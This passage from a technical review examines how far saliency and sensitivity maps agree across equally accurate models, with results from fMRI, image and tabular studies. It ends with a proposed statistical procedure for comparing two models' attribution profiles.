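Every analysis therefore gets two numbers, one for prediction and one for the map. The method also works for a single person, as *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI* shows by splitting one scanning run in half.

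Rasmussen and colleagues used NPAIRS in their checkerboard experiment, splitting their six subjects into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model assigned to the correct class.

| Task | Accuracy | Reproducibility, squared map | Reproducibility, signed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate conditions | 0.923 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| "Left or right" against "both or neither" | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

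If each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.81 means that the shared pattern accounts for 81% of each map's variance. This could underestimate the percentage for a model trained on all six subjects, since each model here was trained on only three. It could also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the model's settings to maximise accuracy and reproducibility on the same splits.

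Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in reproducibility. *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Hansen and Madsen, 2010) compared three classifiers on scans of eight people tapping the fingers of their left or right hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.1% | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 0.89 |
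| Relevance vector machine | 98.0% | 0.44 |

The relevance vector machine built its decision rule from only three training scans on average, while the support vector machine used 64 of 80. When trained on a different half of the subjects, the relevance vector machine relies on different scans, which probably explains its unstable map. This instability was hard to detect from accuracy, which fell by only about one percentage point.

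NPAIRS users often choose the settings that bring prediction accuracy and map reproducibility closest to a perfect score of 1 on both. By that rule, logistic regression is the best choice here, although it isn't the most accurate. In *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012) found a trade-off between accuracy and reproducibility, and warned that tuning for accuracy alone can hide known parts of a brain network.

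### Neural networks trained on different data

These classifiers have no random starting weights, so the differences between their maps came from the choice of subjects. Neural networks add a second source of variation because their starting weights are random.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers on two separate halves of ImageNet. For the same picture, the two networks' SmoothGrad maps were considerably more alike than their plain gradient maps, but the SmoothGrad maps could also look very different from the plain gradient maps.

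Ye and Farnia derived limits for both effects. The distance between the smoothed and plain gradients is at most a constant times σ√m, where σ is the noise level and m is the number of features. The limit on how much replacing one training example can change the map shrinks as σ grows. They describe this improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but their theorem raises 1/σ to a power below one, so the limit shrinks more slowly. Because both results are upper limits, the evidence that smoothing trades one property for the other comes mainly from the experiments.

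In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) trained InceptionV3 twice and also found considerable differences between the two networks' maps for every method they tried. When they compared InceptionV3 with another architecture, SmoothGrad gave the least similar maps and Grad-CAM the most similar. This seems to conflict with Ye and Farnia's result. SmoothGrad may have averaged over too few noisy copies of the input, leaving sampling error that differs from map to map.

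*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports a similar test on networks that diagnose glaucoma from retinal photographs. It used seven saliency methods to compare networks from five cross-validation folds. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between two networks' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25, which is very low given that any two networks in ordinary five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their training images. The correlations were higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

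### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Even with identical data, training has at least three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues tested these separately in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that do a task about equally well.) For each setting, they trained 100 networks that differed in only one source and another 100 that differed in all three.

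Apicella and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units for three tabular datasets, which had 21 to 617 features, and a 20-layer ResNet for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared only networks whose accuracy was close to the best in their group, with a tolerance between 0.1 and 3 percentage points, and only on inputs where both networks predicted the same class. They made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured agreement as the share of top-ranked features that two maps had in common, counting the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of all features.

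Varying the starting weights changed the maps most. Agreement between maps was generally about as low when all three sources of randomness varied, and higher when only the data order or dropout varied. All four methods showed this pattern, but it was weaker on the image datasets. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps and describe their order in words, so the result ranks the sources but does not give a measured size for each one's effect.

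Two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are, and only the spread around that average changes with the number of features. The average chance overlap is therefore the same on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, as on a small table, although they suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10.

The starting weights may explain more. Melamed and colleagues proved for simple networks that training leaves the initial gradient unchanged in directions where the data never vary. In the groups that varied only data order or dropout, all 100 networks had the same starting weights, so any part of the initial gradient that survived training was identical across them and raised their agreement. This would also fit the weaker pattern on images, since Shah and colleagues found that trained gradients on image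 datasets were unrelated to the initial ones. A baseline that keeps the starting weights fixed could therefore make maps look more reproducible than they are.

Average accuracy hardly depended on the source of randomness. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, it stayed between 86.6% and 86.8%. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes. This figure makes disagreement look greater than it is, because an image counts even if only one of the 100 networks differs from the rest.

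Showing that two models are equally accurate is also harder than it seems. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and architecture, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. A statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group. But in one group, which classified breast ultrasound images, accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points. A gap that large can go undetected only if there are few test images. "Not significantly different" is therefore too weak a definition of equal accuracy, and researchers should also state the largest gap they would accept.

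### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Surrogates often belong to a different class of model from the original, such as a decision tree that imitates a network. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much a model's class affects its explanations. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. It used SHAP, which doesn't need gradients, because a tree's output is a series of flat steps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a sensitivity map would be blank.

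For each test example on which all five models predicted the same class, Thackshanaramana computed the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the study used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression. With LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap on five datasets was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which would make different models look more alike, and either explanation could be right.

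A second experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training as the cause of these differences. On the same training data, the profiles from two runs of XGBoost (a popular tree-based method) with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper concludes that training variation explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and column of the data, so the seed has almost no effect. The two runs probably produced the same model, so the experiment is a poor test of how much retraining can change a profile.

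A third experiment included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The correlation between a neural network and a tree-based surrogate is 0.509, only about 0.04 below the baseline of 0.552 between two neural networks. It is therefore not strong evidence that the network and the surrogate work differently. A similar correlation would be much stronger evidence of a difference if the original were tree-based, because the baseline there is 0.717. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the result for neural networks complicates the paper's main claim.

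In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression models predicted income from census data. For 200 people on whom the models agreed, marital status, relationship and occupation consistently ranked highest for XGBoost, while years of education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex, so the two models could be getting much of the same information from different columns. An auditor checking for sex discrimination might still clear XGBoost and flag logistic regression based on these rankings.

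### Whether explanations can tell the models apart

If two models make the same predictions for different reasons, good explanations should show that their reasons differ. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (January 2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues asked whether measures of explanation quality can be used to identify the right explanation.

Rawal and colleagues tested ten classifiers on three datasets about credit and crime. On real data, these classifiers decide only by a protected feature, such as race or gender. To hide this from LIME or SHAP, they respond instead to one or two irrelevant features on the artificial inputs those methods create. The team wrote explanations that each named a single feature, then checked whether each measure scored the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming irrelevant ones.

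| Measure | How it works | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | changes the features called important; a large effect is good | 3 of 10 |
| PGU | changes the features called unimportant; a small effect is good | 7 of 10 |
| AXE | predicts the model's answers from the features called important | 0 of 10 |

AXE, Rawal and colleagues' own measure, finds the real examples most similar to each example on the named features and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that example. It never creates artificial inputs, so this trick can't affect its results. The test also suits AXE because the model's predictions on real data depend only on the protected feature.

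But AXE uses only a model's predictions on the dataset, so any given explanation gets the same score for two models that agree on every example. In the earlier example, two thermometers have equal readings, and one model returns x₁ while the other returns x₂. For both models, an explanation that names x₁ gets the same score as one that names x₂, so AXE scores don't show which thermometer a model uses. Finding out requires inputs on which the thermometers differ. PGI and PGU can use such inputs, and some of their "wrong" results may be correct for the artificial inputs, where the classifiers do respond to the irrelevant features.

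### Unreliable maps or different models

Sensitivity maps may differ between equally accurate models because they accurately reflect differences in which inputs the models use, or because the maps are unreliable and the models use much the same inputs.

For plain gradients, the first reading can't be literally true, because models with different derivatives respond differently to very small changes. Whether they also respond differently to changes of a realistic size remains open.

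When two equally accurate models have different sensitivity maps, we can test whether the difference matters by changing the inputs by a realistic amount and comparing how well three maps predict one model's response: its own map, the other model's map, and the average of the two. If the model's own map is clearly the best predictor, the models differ in a way that matters for changes of that size. If its own map predicts no better than the other model's, and the average predicts better than both, the differences between the maps are mostly noise.

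Two extreme cases show what the results could look like. The first compares the rippled function x + 0.01·sin(10,000x) with its mirror image x − 0.01·sin(10,000x). Their gradients at x = 0 are 101 and −99, and the test raises x by 0.1. The second compares the two thermometer models, and the test raises x₁ alone by 1. The table gives the error in predicting the first model's response.

| Pair of models | Own map | Other model's map | Average map |
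|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled functions | 9.99 | 10.01 | 0.008 |
| Thermometers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two rippled functions are practically the same model at this scale, although their gradients have opposite signs. The thermometer models do differ, and averaging their maps gives a worse description of each.

Existing evidence does not settle how much profiles differ between equally accurate models. In Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-replacement test, other networks' maps scored better than a standard network's own, but this could be due to noise or to the test rewarding maps that find the object. Ye and Farnia's smoothing result fits both explanations, because smoothing removes noise but can also blur real differences. A network trained for another task would be a useful control. If smoothing makes its maps just as similar to the first network's, the similarity is little evidence of what equally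 accurate models share. For the census models, one could change the sex column, leave the relationship column alone, and compare the predictions.

How much the variation matters also depends on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia point out that debugging requires a map faithful to the one model in use, while scientific discovery requires a pattern that persists when the model is retrained.

### A procedure for comparing two models

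The following procedure is the author's synthesis, not a published standard.

1. Choose the test inputs, the output to differentiate and the averaging rule in advance, along with the largest accuracy gap that will count as equal. Log-probabilities are a safer output than scores.
2. Train at least four copies of each model, with different starting weights, data orders and dropout. Record each seed separately.
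3. Compute the JS between the profiles of every pair of copies. Pairs of the same model give the between-seed baseline, and the other pairs give the comparison of interest.
4. Shuffle the features of one profile many times and recompute the JS. The average is the shuffled-feature baseline, which shows what unrelated profiles would score.
5. Resample the inputs with replacement, about 1,000 times, to get bootstrap intervals for all these figures.
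6. Report the average JS per input and the gradient cosine beside the JS of the profiles.
7. Report how noisy the maps are, and test whether each map predicts its own model's responses best.

Pairs that share a model are not independent, so a test that treats every pair as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by regrouping whole models at random and checking how often the two groups differ as much as the real ones do. With three copies of each model, there are only ten ways to form two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Step 2 calls for four copies because that lowers the minimum to 1/35, or about 0.03. With five copies, the minimum is 1/126, or about 0.008.

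A surrogate imitates one particular model, so the most useful baseline for it is the distance between that model's profile and the profiles of its retrained copies. If the surrogate's profile is closer to the original's than theirs are, the surrogate describes that profile better than a retrained copy would.

The two baselines put a divergence on a meaningful scale:

(JS between models − between-seed JS) / (shuffled JS − between-seed JS)

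The result is 0 if the two models differ no more than retrained copies do, and 1 if their profiles are as far apart as unrelated ones. For example, the profiles (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0064. The value for unrelated profiles is the average over all orderings of the second profile, which is 0.028, far below the theoretical maximum of 0.69. The result is 0.17 if retrained copies differ by 0.002, but only 0.02 if they differ by 0.006, in which case the same divergence is no longer a reason for concern.

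Shuffling a profile's pixels gives too easy a baseline for photographs, because most profiles are smooth and bright in the middle, and shuffling removes both properties. A profile from a network trained for a different task on the same photographs is a harder and fairer baseline.

The bootstrap should use the same resampled inputs for both models, and should resample patients rather than scans if some patients have several scans. JS can't be negative, so a small sample tends to inflate it. Recomputing the baselines on the same inputs makes this inflation easier to detect. The intervals reflect only variation from the choice of inputs, since the between-seed baseline covers variation from training.

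The checks in steps 6 and 7 are needed because noise can make two profiles agree falsely while making individual maps disagree. A simple measure of map noise is the correlation between an input's map before and after a very slight random change to the input. It also helps to report how far each profile is from equal shares, and to repeat the comparison with light smoothing at two or three noise levels. If the models still differ from each other more than retrained copies of the same model do, and each model's own map best predicts its responses, the models probably depend on different inputs.
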